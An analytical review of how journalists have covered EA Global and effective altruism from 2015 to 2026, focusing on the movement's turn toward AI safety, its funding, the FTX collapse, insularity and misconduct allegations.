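# Press coverage of EA Global and its portrayal of AI-focused effective altruism

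## EA Global and the first press reports, 2013 to 2017

EA Global (EAG) is the main conference series of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others, and then act on it. The series is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which has its roots in Oxford and supports the wider movement. People must apply to attend. Journalists have written about the conference since 2015, and the prominence of artificial intelligence among attendees' interests has been a theme since the first reports. Coverage of the movement as a whole grew much heavier in 2022 and 2023, around the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor and was later convicted of fraud.

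Effective altruists call the broad problems they work on cause areas. These include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control. Many who choose it want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Some are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, describes effective altruism in *Effective Altruism* as a project rather than a set of normative commitments, so members can agree on the method and still disagree about whether global health or AI safety should come first.

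### The conference

In 2013, before CEA was involved, Leverage Research held the first big gathering, a seven-day EA Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the keynote speakers were the philosopher Peter Singer, the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, also attended.

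The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began in 2011 as an umbrella for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. According to CEA's *Our history*, it started running EA Global in 2015. Julia Wise of CEA recalled in a tenth-anniversary post (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025) that the first three conferences, in Mountain View (California), Oxford and Melbourne, took place within a single month. The organisers again planned three conferences for 2026, in San Francisco, London and the eastern United States.

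In 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also began helping local organisers put on regional conferences called EAGx, a name modelled on TEDx. CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that CEA picks the speakers and handles admissions for EA Global, while local organisers do both for EAGx, with CEA's money and support. EAGx is for people from the region who know the core ideas and want to learn how to act on them, whereas most people EA Global is meant for already do so, often as their job.

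Both kinds of event last two or three days. They include talks and workshops, but attendees spend much of the weekend in one-to-one meetings. They request these through an event app, where their profiles list what they work on and what help they can offer. Charlotte Darnell, who has been to ten EA Globals, writes in the Centre for Effective Altruism post that some people book these meetings back to back, looking for jobs, collaborators or comments on a project, while others sit in talks and think hard about which problem matters most. Career advice is widely available, and the app includes a jobs board.

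*EA Global admissions bar* describes how CEA's events team chooses attendees. One staff member reads each application, and one or two more review borderline cases. They consider whether applicants understand the core ideas and are in a position to advance in a career that fits those ideas, or to help others do so. Thoughtful dissent is acceptable, but wanting mainly to meet like-minded people is a reason for rejection. Most applicants are admitted (about 84% in 2024), and the criteria have changed over the years, so today's rules shouldn't be assumed to apply to 2015. Still, a reporter at a recent EA Global meets people who have arranged their working lives around the movement, a different group from everyone who has given to a malaria charity because GiveWell recommended it.

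### Musk first, then Vox

Press interest in the Mountain View conference started with Elon Musk. HuffPost's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, a preview published the month before, reported that Musk would explain why he thought advanced AI was the "biggest existential threat" to humanity. In January Musk had given $10 million for research into making AI beneficial. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, called him "almost the perfect effective altruist". The preview also covered the rest of the agenda, including farm animals, unconditional cash for very poor people in Africa, and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

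Two reports came out on 3 August, the day after the conference closed, both with Musk in the headline. Melody Guan, in the Huffington Post, described a weekend at what her title called history's largest gathering of effective altruists. She featured the AI panel prominently and quoted a panellist, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, on "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race". She also mentioned talks on poverty, animal advocacy and policy, and workshops on career choice. Tess Townsend, in the business magazine Inc., led with Musk's message that AI was coming and people should prepare for it.

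A week later, Vox published *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), a much more critical account by Dylan Matthews, a journalist friendly to the movement who had attended the same weekend. He credited GiveWell with saving lives and effective altruists with taking factory farming seriously. But he wrote that a movement that had begun mostly with global poverty was becoming one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse, and several attendees had told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews linked the change to the movement's makeup, which he described as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and wrote that the computer science majors had persuaded each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. He also worried that raising money to expand the movement could, if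 taken too far, leave it good at growing but not necessarily good at helping anyone.

Matthews also objected to the arithmetic he kept hearing. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, he reckoned, about 3 quadrillion people will have lived in all. An AI safety project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 3,000 expected lives, three times as many as a charity certain to save 1,000 people from malaria. If the project lowers the chance by only one in a quadrillion, it saves three expected lives, far fewer than the charity. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish those two chances, and Matthews complained that people simply make such numbers up. He then took the larger figure of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 lives could lie ahead if humanity spreads between the stars and learns to run minds on computers. With that many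 lives at stake, the AI project beats the malaria charity unless its effect is smaller than one in 10^49, and almost anything else would beat the charity too. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a later blog post, reprints Matthews's example of a wizard who wants $10 for a spell to prevent extinction. By this reasoning you should pay the wizard, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

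These two objections are separate and somewhat hard to reconcile. The answer depends on a probability that nobody knows if there are 3 quadrillion future people. With 10^52, the probability hardly matters, but the argument proves too much.

Other outlets quickly picked up Matthews's Vox article. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised it the next day, including his remark that the AI panel, with Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI, was the "most hyped event" of the conference. A day after that, Boing Boing (2015) ran a long extract with a much cruder summary, saying that computer scientists had led the movement to rank a coming AI uprising far above every other humanitarian effort. Matthews had described a drift and admitted that he might be overgeneralising. Both outlets relied on his article, so neither adds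 to his first-hand account of the conference at Google.

### The replies

Farquhar and Hutchinson (2015) gave the best-known answer in *Effective Altruism is a Big Tent*, posted on the movement's online forum on 24 August. Both worked within CEA. Sebastian Farquhar had joined it to set up a research project on global priorities, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Seb Farquhar*, and Michelle Hutchinson ran Giving What We Can, then part of CEA, according to Jacy (2015), in *EA Interview Series*. They call CEA "our organisation", but state in a footnote that several colleagues contributed without seeing the final draft and that the piece gives only their own two views, so it was not CEA's official position.

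They answered the complaint about a drift from poverty to AI by saying that choosing between problems had always been half of the project, and that people who do it honestly will come to different conclusions. They noted that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and others still worked mainly on the developing world. They also pointed out that Matthews had written chiefly about one panel, and that just before it the audience had heard Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy. They granted that the concern about AI was speculative, but said that governments change more slowly than technology does, and that a minority of effective altruists thought the right number of people working on it was "quite a bit above zero".

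They rejected the "rounding error" talk outright. They called dismissing the suffering of people in poverty "not defensible" and said it was also a mistake on longtermist grounds, because healthier and better-educated people make economies grow and permanently raise living standards. They conceded that the movement could do better on diversity and mentioned a full-time staff member for inclusivity. They also found "some truth" in the charge of self-congratulation. They did not answer Matthews's point about tiny probabilities or his suggestion that the attendees' backgrounds explained their interest in AI.

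The programme supports the "big tent" description. Besides Fuller's presentation, it included a talk on why effective altruists should put global poverty first, which the speaker published as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). In a 2014 survey of 813 effective altruists, reported in the EA Forum history, poverty also had the most support, at 71%. But respondents could choose several causes, and 54% backed at least one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future, so these were not fringe concerns. Matthews's starting point is too neat, because the survey and the presence of MIRI's staff at the 2013 summit show that concern about AI was in the movement before EA Global existed. He was right about the direction of change. Support for the long-term causes grew slightly in later surveys, and from around 2014 Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker (funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz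 and Cari Tuna, and now called Coefficient Giving), increasingly funded work on existential risk.

Wiblin (2015) disputed the line about computer science majors in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, pointing out that the early believers in AI risk were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. That seems fair as history, and Bostrom is an example, but it explains less about why the idea caught on with the people Matthews met. Before the conference, Alterman had told HuffPost that Google had more effective altruists than any other company, and that programmers and finance people took to the movement because they were already used to optimising things. So the organisers also saw a link between occupation and outlook, though a milder one than class interest.

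Matthews's arithmetic got a quicker response. On 11 August, Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, criticised factual errors and thin background research, but said Matthews had written about half of his favourite articles on the movement. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who gave some of his own donations to existential-risk charities, published *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) on Slate Star Codex the next day. Matthews had said that a $1,000 gift to MIRI might cut the risk by something like 10^-17 or something like 10^-66, and that nobody could know which. Alexander replied that nobody should ever use the second number. He calculated that the combined odds of a researcher being sucked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists in quick succession, during an exactly tied election between Trump and Sanders, along with two lottery wins, were about 10^-65,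 which is ten times Matthews's low estimate.

It is a good answer to the complaint about made-up numbers, since it shows that even invented probabilities have limits, but it doesn't address the wizard. If any believable number is enough to make the case for AI safety, then the case rests on the size of the future, which is what made Matthews suspicious. Alexander agreed that such arguments are shaky and said that the AI risk movement seldom used them, but Matthews reported that they were the common response he got at the conference. Both may be right, if the researchers had better arguments than the people in the corridors.

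### San Francisco, 2017

Two years later Alexander attended EA Global himself, at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, and described it in a Hunter S. Thompson parody, Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017). The first half covers the respectable parts of the conference. GiveWell analysts described directing $260 million to charities, mostly ones fighting malaria and parasites. 80,000 Hours coached many students throughout the day in a side room, and Alexander, whose own profession the group had judged low-impact, avoided it. A former vice-president of PETA said that people would keep eating meat and that the answer was to make better substitutes.

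His conversations away from the stage were stranger. He talked to people who wanted to reduce the suffering of wild animals, for example with more humane insecticides, others who hoped to re-engineer happiness in the brain, and some who wondered whether fundamental particles could suffer. These interests overlapped with more conventional ones. Someone would give a talk on river blindness in Nigeria, then say over lunch that they worried about synthetic biology taking over the ecosystem. In his closing speech, MacAskill told everyone to "keep EA weird" and showed a slide of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. The piece barely touches on AI safety beyond that slide, which is odd given how prominent the subject was in the 2015 coverage.

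Matthews and Alexander noticed much the same habit of following arguments further than most people would. Matthews attributed it to who had come. Alexander thought it was what happens when kind people take suffering seriously and also do the calculations, and as evidence he described a speaker who stopped on a walk to rescue a worm from the pavement and apologised for wasting his time. Alexander wrote as a sympathiser, aimed to amuse, and sought out the odd people, so his piece doesn't show how common they were. In *Two different events, two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks*, another guest that year called the event "more like a religious gathering" after looking for a drink and finding only Coke and Sprite.

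## The 2022 profiles: a growing movement with new money

In 2022, effective altruism became a subject for the large general magazines. Vox, TIME and the New Yorker all ran long articles on it in the days before 16 August, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism. The New York Times followed in October. The articles were profiles of the movement, and above all of MacAskill, rather than conference reports. They described people who took morality unusually seriously, had suddenly become rich, and were turning towards AI and the far future.

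### TIME in Oxford

TIME published its cover story, *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022), on 10 August. Bajekal covered the conferences in one sentence, writing that about 6,000 people would attend them that year in cities including Prague, Singapore and San Francisco. This figure isn't for EA Global alone, since Prague and Singapore hosted EAGx events.

In July she met MacAskill at Trajan House, a glass-walled building in Oxford that several EA organisations share with the university. It had a small gym, a nap room, weekly yoga classes and lunch from vegan caterers. CEA had started in the basement of an estate agent's, where about a dozen people ate bread and hummus, and it now had an annual budget of $28 million. MacAskill told her he sometimes missed the basement. He defended the comforts as good for productivity and well-being, said "We don't want to go for obscene luxury", and argued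 that what mattered was how much impact they were having. He lived on £26,000 a year and gave away the rest of his income.

His own frugality is a good answer to anyone who suspects him of getting rich from charity. It is a weaker defence of the building, because the claim that a nap room leads to enough extra good to justify its cost is very hard to check, and Bajekal didn't try to check it.

Bajekal's figures also give a rough idea of how far funding had shifted to longtermist causes. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave out more than $440 million in 2021, a third of it to global health and development, 28% to longtermist work and 18% to animal welfare. The longtermist share, about $125 million, covered biosecurity and the growth of the EA community as well as AI safety. Bankman-Fried's newer FTX Future Fund, by contrast, gave mostly to longtermist causes. It had committed more than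 $130 million within four months of its launch, about as much as Open Philanthropy had spent on longtermist work in all of 2021. She put the combined wealth of Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz at more than $26 billion, well above the endowment of the Ford Foundation. Nearly half of that belonged to Bankman-Fried, who had lost it by the end of 2022.

She treated AI as one danger among several, alongside man-made pathogens, nuclear weapons and climate change. She reported that some effective altruists worried the movement would forget the urgent suffering that had led them to join. MacAskill replied that the world spends far more on foreign humanitarian aid than on AI safety, pandemic preparedness and preventing nuclear war, so a small movement can do a lot by shifting a little money towards these neglected problems. His argument is about where additional money does the most good, so it weakens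 as billionaires start funding those problems.

Bajekal told her readers that she had found 80,000 Hours as a student, signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014, and was giving about 15% of her pre-tax income, mostly to EA-recommended charities working on global health, climate and animal welfare. She had never been to an EA event or met any of the leading figures before she began reporting, and she wrote that effective altruists "just didn't seem like *my* people". This background shows in the article, which is warm about giving and a little puzzled by the people in the movement. She also included objections, among them the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's complaint that effective altruism is either a radical demand or something every decent person already accepts.

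### The New Yorker's doubts about money

The New Yorker profile was harder on the spending. MacAskill's movement had set out to help the global poor and now worried about runaway AI. *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022) started from the question, printed under its title, of whether the movement's members had seen the threats clearly or lost their way. The magazine ran the piece in its 15 August issue as *Do Better*.

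Lewis-Kraus described the movement spending money on its own community, on the reasoning that a few thousand dollars was well spent if it might recruit the next Bankman-Fried. He noted a resemblance to multilevel marketing, where each recruit's value lies in the recruits who come after. He also observed that placing a very high value on an effective altruist's time can justify almost any convenience. His examples included laundry services for undergraduate groups and what one person called "retreats to teach people how to run retreats". MacAskill had used a more restrained version of this argument to defend Trajan House. Josh Morrison, a kidney donor who founded a pandemic-response organisation, had commented on the movement's forum that "the Ponzi-ishness of the whole thing" bothered him, referring to the recruitment spending. Nobody in the article accused FTX of fraud.

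But Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (which Bostrom founded), did criticize Bankman-Fried's influence. She complained to Lewis-Kraus that everybody was now in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, and that people had to sit through three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried because he had the money. She argued that people had taken skill at trading cryptocurrency as skill at public policy.

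His best-known line on AI was that it seemed convenient for a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists to conclude that humanity's future was safest with moral philosophers and computer scientists. Matthews had said much the same about computer science majors in 2015. Effective altruists replied that people who worry about someone else's field get called cranks and people who worry about their own get accused of delusions of grandeur, so no one can raise the alarm. That complaint is fair, but a convenient conclusion still needs more checking than an inconvenient one, particularly when the people who reached it also receive the grants.

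Lewis-Kraus was ambivalent about whether the movement had lost its way. He wrote that it could look like a "chipper doomsday cult" from outside, but that its members saw themselves as only trying to work out how to use limited resources, which he thought most charities and governments did with too little thought. This defends the movement's method more than the conclusions it had led to, and leaves the question about AI largely unanswered.

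### Matthews, seven years on

Matthews left the 2015 conference at Google worried that attention to AI was crowding out concern for the poor. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, his history of the movement, published by Vox on 8 August 2022, he wrote that effective altruism had changed his life "overwhelmingly for the better". He said it had got him out of the narrow world of Washington politics and inspired him to co-found Future Perfect, the Vox section that published the history.

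The most striking change is in his view of the strange conversations among effective altruists, which had been part of the trouble in 2015 but were now what he most wanted to protect. He described gatherings where one person was studying whether ultraviolet light could cut viral illness, another was developing food that people could eat after a nuclear war or an AI disaster, and a third was trying to find out whether insects are conscious. After that, he said, it was hard to sit through another panel on tax rates. He didn't say which gatherings he meant, so the passage can't be counted as a report from EA Global, but it resembles what Alexander saw in 2017.

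The turn to longtermism still made Matthews anxious, as did the movement's growing interest in politics, where Bankman-Fried had talked of spending more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. His greatest fear now was that so much depended on "a handful of mega-donors" and that it "could all come crashing down". He weighed these worries against the movement's record on malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation had raised $460 million, largely thanks to GiveWell's recommendation, and MacAskill credited it with saving around 100,000 lives. Matthews thought that was, if anything, a lower bound on what the movement had achieved.

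In the same month, Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded Vox's Future Perfect section $200,000 for a reporting project, so Vox was receiving some of the new money it was covering. The section disclosed the grant in full that December, in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). The grant probably doesn't explain the tone of Matthews's article, since he had been friendly to the movement for years and the article warned about depending on this kind of donor.

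The New York Times was the last to cover the story, with a profile of MacAskill by Nicholas Kulish in October. Kulish mentioned EA Global as the place where Musk sat on the AI panel in 2015, but wrote very little about what happens at the conference. He also remarked that the movement's AI causes could sound like science fiction.

### Was it a publicity campaign?

In September, the critic Torres (2022) called this attention a "media blitz" and the second phase of a plan in *Selling "longtermism"*, an article for Salon. According to Torres, longtermists had first quietly courted governments and billionaires, and were now selling longtermism to the public through articles by or about MacAskill in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian and TIME, and on the BBC.

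Torres's evidence mostly concerns how much effective altruists think about marketing. MacAskill had written that early members chose the movement's name with branding in mind. In 2019 he considered two definitions of longtermism, the stronger of which held that long-run outcomes should concern us most. He found the stronger view more plausible but recommended the weaker definition, partly because policymakers and business leaders would find it attractive. CEA had a long document of advice on talking to journalists. Another effective altruist had advised reaching "good communicators and thought leaders early" so that people would first hear of the movement from someone impressive.

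None of this shows how any particular profile came about, but there is better evidence, much of it from people who liked the book. In May 2022 Julia Wise of CEA wrote *EA will likely get more attention soon* on behalf of staff at CEA, Open Philanthropy and the Forethought Foundation who were preparing for the publicity. Most EA organisations had done little or nothing to seek coverage for several years, and these staff now planned to be more active. Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review* (2022) that the burst of publicity was "no mystery", since a well-funded and well-organised movement had decided to make longtermism famous and had succeeded. Piper, in *What We Owe The Future*, a review in Asterisk, recalled that advertisements for the book were everywhere, whereas MacAskill's previous book had a modest launch. MacAskill told effective altruists on publication day that the recent attention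 had come in the run-up to the book.

There was a campaign, which explains the timing, but its size is less certain. Torres elsewhere put the promotional budget at roughly $10 million, but effective altruists questioned the source of that figure and how much of the spending was the publisher's.

The campaign may not have decided what journalists wrote. Three days before the book came out, Axios reported that MacAskill was on a "media tour" and that nearly all the coverage had been positive, even though longtermism was highly controversial in philanthropy. But its examples included pieces MacAskill had written himself for the BBC and the New York Times. Such essays are promotional by nature, and Torres lumped them together with the reported profiles. Axios itself was unimpressed by the movement, describing it as an arm of Big Philanthropy that provided six-figure incomes to Western professionals.

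The New Yorker profile fits poorly with Torres's view that such coverage was part of a sales effort. Lewis-Kraus suspected that he was being managed, and wondered whether a swim with MacAskill in a freezing lake was a calculated show of spontaneity. He reported that a core group controlled the movement's public messaging and had debated how to say that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". He also reported that Cremer felt MacAskill had listened to her criticisms perfunctorily and done nothing, a passage Torres quoted in Salon as evidence against MacAskill.

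The charge fits the book better than it fits the reporters. In *The Long Long Long Run*, Reich and Manuali asked what to make of a philosopher who weakens the logic of an argument to keep it palatable. Torres's main example was digital people, the computer-run minds on which Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives is based. MacAskill hardly mentioned them in the book. When asked about this on Reddit, he said he had wanted to discuss them but ran out of space. Torres guessed that he feared the idea would sound too weird. Either explanation could be true, but readers who met longtermism through the book got a tamer version than people at the 2015 conference had. The philosopher Alice Crary, a critic of the movement, later wrote of a "blitz of largely positive media attention" (Crary 2023), almost the same phrase Torres had used.

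Effective altruists were mostly pleased with the profiles. MacAskill called the TIME story "beautiful" and Bajekal an exceptional writer. In a forum discussion, *Cover story on EA in Time magazine*, one commenter was surprised at how good the story was, because they were used to journalists calling the movement a cult or making fun of people in technology. Another credited MacAskill's publicists. Effective altruists thought the New Yorker profile was more ambitious but more flawed. One objection was that Lewis-Kraus had described belief in an AI catastrophe as a kind of comfort, when some people had found it so distressing that they left the movement. Another was that he had left out the main argument for spending on recruitment, which is that many causes were short of skilled people rather than money.

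Commenters also doubted how far the publicity had reached. A university organiser informally polled students outside a dining hall and found that fewer than one in ten had heard of effective altruism. The publicity spread further in November, and Wise (2022) wrote in *Media attention on EA (again)* that the attention she had predicted had certainly arrived, "and not for the reason I expected".

### Back at the conference, New York 2025

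*Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), a much later first-person essay published in The Point on 17 September 2026, opens at the conference itself. Harry Levov arrived for EA Global on a wet Friday in October 2025, at the Sheraton just north of Times Square. He walked through a lobby full of Brazilian businessmen with squash racquets and found a table in a quiet hallway downstairs. A young Englishman wrote Levov's name on an index card for his lanyard, and another young man handed him a grey shirt decorated with Victorian-style drawings of birds. The captions read that the world is awful, that it is better than it once was, and that it can still be much better.

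Levov then described his first encounter with the movement, at a college near the farm where he was working. Zachary Robinson, a prominent effective altruist, told the audience Peter Singer's story of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone would ruin their clothes to save the child, and Singer argues that we have the same duty to strangers dying far away. Levov was so busy thinking of objections that he missed most of the rest of the talk. Afterwards he and his friends walked around the farm's garden criticizing effective altruism, and one of them held up a ripe tomato as proof that the world is a mysterious place.

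Levov introduced readers to the conference through the parable of the pond, which is how many young effective altruists come to the movement, whereas the journalists of 2015 had used Musk and the AI panel. Levov wrote that he made "a determined effort to forget the parable", but it began to bother him.

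## The critical accounts: wealth, closed circles and fear of AI

The harshest coverage describes effective altruists as a rich, inward-looking circle, many of them from elite universities and the technology industry, who have decided that the world's biggest problem is the one they already found most interesting. Matthews made this criticism in 2015, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy quoted his complaint that the movement's ideas reflected its members' "class position and interests". MIT Technology Review, 1843 (The Economist's magazine for long articles), New York and the New Statesman added detail between October 2022 and November 2023. All four wrote about the movement as a whole and mentioned its conferences only in passing.

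Together, the critical accounts complain that effective altruists spend charitable money on themselves, keep power among a small number of similar people, and let their fear of AI draw money and talent away from people who are suffering now. These complaints support each other, since a group of friends is badly placed to judge its own spending or to notice that the cause it favours is also the field it works in. But one complaint can be true without the others, because a cliquish group may still be frugal or right about AI.

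### What the FTX collapse changed

Before FTX collapsed, reporters mostly asked how Bankman-Fried's money would affect the movement. In October 2022, Rebecca Ackermann's *Inside effective altruism* in MIT Technology Review reported that Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year, and asked why the wealthy should get to decide where such sums go. After he lost his fortune a month later, reporters asked where it had come from, whether charities would have to return their grants, who had vouched for him, and whether the movement's ideas had encouraged him to gamble.

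In *The good delusion*, an article for 1843, Kinstler (2022) wrote that Sam Bankman-Fried's fall raised the question of whether his belief that he was doing the right thing justified some of his recklessness. The article came out four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, but most of its material was older. Kinstler had been hearing from disillusioned effective altruists for two years, and much of their criticism would apply even if FTX had survived.

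*Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?* (Van Zuylen-Wood, 2022), in New York magazine, looks at who had been relying on Bankman-Fried's money. Rocky Schwartz was the director of Effective Altruism NYC, which was funded by CEA, and CEA had received a $14 million grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Her predecessor had been running a crypto hedge fund that capped his salary at $70,000 and gave most of its profits to charity. The fund lost 80% of its holdings when FTX failed. Neither of them sounds like someone who had been living well on charity, but their stories are evidence of how much the movement had come to depend on Bankman-Fried.

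By the following autumn, coverage was questioning the movement's leaders. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) appeared in the New Statesman in September, and the magazine updated it in November after the conviction. McBain reported that half the staff of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had quit in 2018, accusing him of being "negligent" and "unethical", and her interviews supported earlier reports that MacAskill and others had been warned repeatedly. In messages later released in a lawsuit, Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" McBain also wrote that nobody had suggested senior effective altruists knew of the fraud, and MacAskill said that even in hindsight he had had no reason to suspect it. One former member called the leaders' failing "philosopher's greed", a wish for more money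 and power behind one's ideology.

### Money spent on itself

McBain gave the best example of spending that seemed hard to reconcile with the movement's principles. The Effective Ventures Foundation, the British umbrella charity that included CEA, paid £15 million for Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century manor house near Oxford, to host retreats and conferences. Open Philanthropy covered the purchase with a £17 million grant. One commenter on the movement's forum wrote, "The hummus and baguettes signal earnestness. Abbey signals scam." Another, who had attended about 70 academic conferences, replied that old and unusual venues make people take ideas more seriously, and suspected that a building from 1480 might promote "multi-century thinking".

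The second commenter could be right, but nobody in the article suggests how to tell whether the effect is worth £15 million. McBain doesn't report that EA Global ever met at the abbey, so the abbey is evidence of the movement's taste in venues, not of what its main conference costs.

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, told McBain that people's thinking changed as money came in. They began to ask whether they should take a taxi instead of the bus, buy a nicer desk or pay more to live near work, if it would make them more productive. "The line of reasoning isn't completely wrong, but that's what makes it risky," she said. She thought a group without strong character and good leadership could drift towards corruption by accident. Her account carries more weight than most outside criticism because she ran the organisation behind EA Global. She left in 2019, which suggests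 this way of thinking began before Bankman-Fried became a major donor.

### Who gets in

The charge of insularity rests mainly on Kinstler's article in 1843, which reported that people had to apply to attend CEA's picnics as well as its conferences and seminars. Simon Jenkins, who founded a group in Birmingham, told her that the movement had become more tightly controlled and more openly elitist. He had once heard someone announce at a pub event that "any Oxbridge grad can get involved", and wondered whether that was now the standard. Jenkins had spent years failing to get a job in the movement, which may have biased him, but the remark is telling if he remembered it correctly. The application requirement is weaker evidence, because CEA admitted most EA Global applicants in 2024, though it may have been more selective when Kinstler was reporting.

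Kinstler's account of the funding is stronger. Open Philanthropy had given more than $35 million to CEA since 2017, more than $10 million to 80,000 Hours and $7.6 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Effective altruists were also encouraging each other to donate to some of the same organisations. When so many employers share a funder, a person who annoys that funder has few other places to work. Many of her sources wanted to stay anonymous because they feared losing grants or jobs. A CEA spokesman denied that the community would retaliate and called free thinking a core value.

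Cremer, who had criticised Bankman-Fried's influence in the New Yorker, asked MacAskill for more openness about how the movement decides whom to invite to its conferences, and for protection for whistleblowers. He said he wanted to support more "critical work", but she felt that she'd had little effect. She and Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, had already revised a paper criticising the field 28 times, and people had warned them that they could lose funding if they published it. The Future of Humanity Institute later funded Cremer's doctorate, but such warnings can silence people even if no one acts on them.

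The demographic figures are the least disputed part of the critics' case. MIT Technology Review cited a 2020 survey in which 71% of effective altruists were male and 76% were white. A 2024 survey found almost the same proportions. These figures describe people who answered surveys about the movement, and the mix at EA Global may differ. Julia Wise of CEA told Ackermann that the movement could not hope to solve such big problems "with only a small segment of people". CEA was supporting a mentorship programme for women and nonbinary people and helping to organise conferences in more parts of the world. Ackermann thought these efforts were limited and noted that CEA had not updated its public diversity page for two years.

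### The allegations of 2023

McBain's sources described a bubble in which people worked together, slept together and saw the same therapists. Earlier that year, TIME had published much more serious accounts from seven women connected to effective altruism, who alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and found support for the women's accounts in documents and from people they had told soon after the alleged incidents.

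Conferences appear in the article mainly as places where people met. One woman said she had met a former boyfriend at an EA conference. She later accused him of sexual misconduct, and a woman who helped run a shared house in San Francisco with him also made an allegation against him. He denied both allegations and said his former girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup. Another woman said that when she was an undergraduate, a speaker she had met at an EA-affiliated conference took her to dinner and quickly suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship. He had held significant roles at two EA organisations. TIME did not place any of the incidents at EA Global. But several women complained that men who controlled career opportunities felt free to pursue younger women, which is relevant to EA Global because many people attend it to look for work.

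Wise acknowledged to TIME that people in the community had experienced sexual harassment. She said she had dealt with roughly 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations, but questioned whether the movement was to blame. Some of the people accused had attended one event years earlier and weren't very involved, she said, and it was hard to separate a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". She has a point about the numbers, because nobody knows how many complaints a comparable group would produce. But her description doesn't fit everyone accused in the article. TIME also described an influential figure whose job included steering promising students towards sought-after posts. One woman said he had her flown to Britain for a job interview, put her up in his home and made a sexual remark when she arrived.

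Some of the criticism came from inside the movement. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), written by a member of the community, called the accounts of misconduct "horrifying and infuriating" and asked what had to change.

*Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023), a March article in Bloomberg Businessweek, places alleged abuse within a wider network of people in the technology industry who shared ideas, funding and homes. It opens with Sonia Joseph, who at 14 read fan fiction in which Harry Potter tests spells by the scientific method. Joseph, who was also one of the women in TIME's article, had told the magazine that when she was 22, a prominent man in AI nearly twice her age defended, over dinner, sexual relationships between older men and very young women, and that she felt he was grooming her. Because both articles draw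 on her experience, they aren't fully independent evidence of how common such behaviour was.

### AI and the people alive now

Timnit Gebru, who researches the harms of existing AI systems, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people. She said it looked like an excuse to think about science fiction and avoid "real people" while billions of dollars went into the work and others starved. After the FTX collapse, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), published in WIRED, argued that reporters were focusing on the crypto scandal and paying too little attention to the movement's influence on AI research. Gebru believed the movement was creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

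The figures show a shift towards AI, but they don't establish whether less money went to the poor as a result. Open Philanthropy had put $260 million into work on the risks of advanced AI since its founding, according to Ackermann. McBain cited an analysis by The Economist that put longtermist causes at 40% of the movement's funding by 2022. Yet Kinstler reported that global health and poverty still received the most money, even as their share fell, and GiveWell directed more than $187 million to malaria nets and medicine in 2021. A smaller share can still be more money if the total is growing. To show that AI spending diverted money from the poor, a critic would need to know what donors like Moskovitz would have funded otherwise, and none of these articles looks into that.

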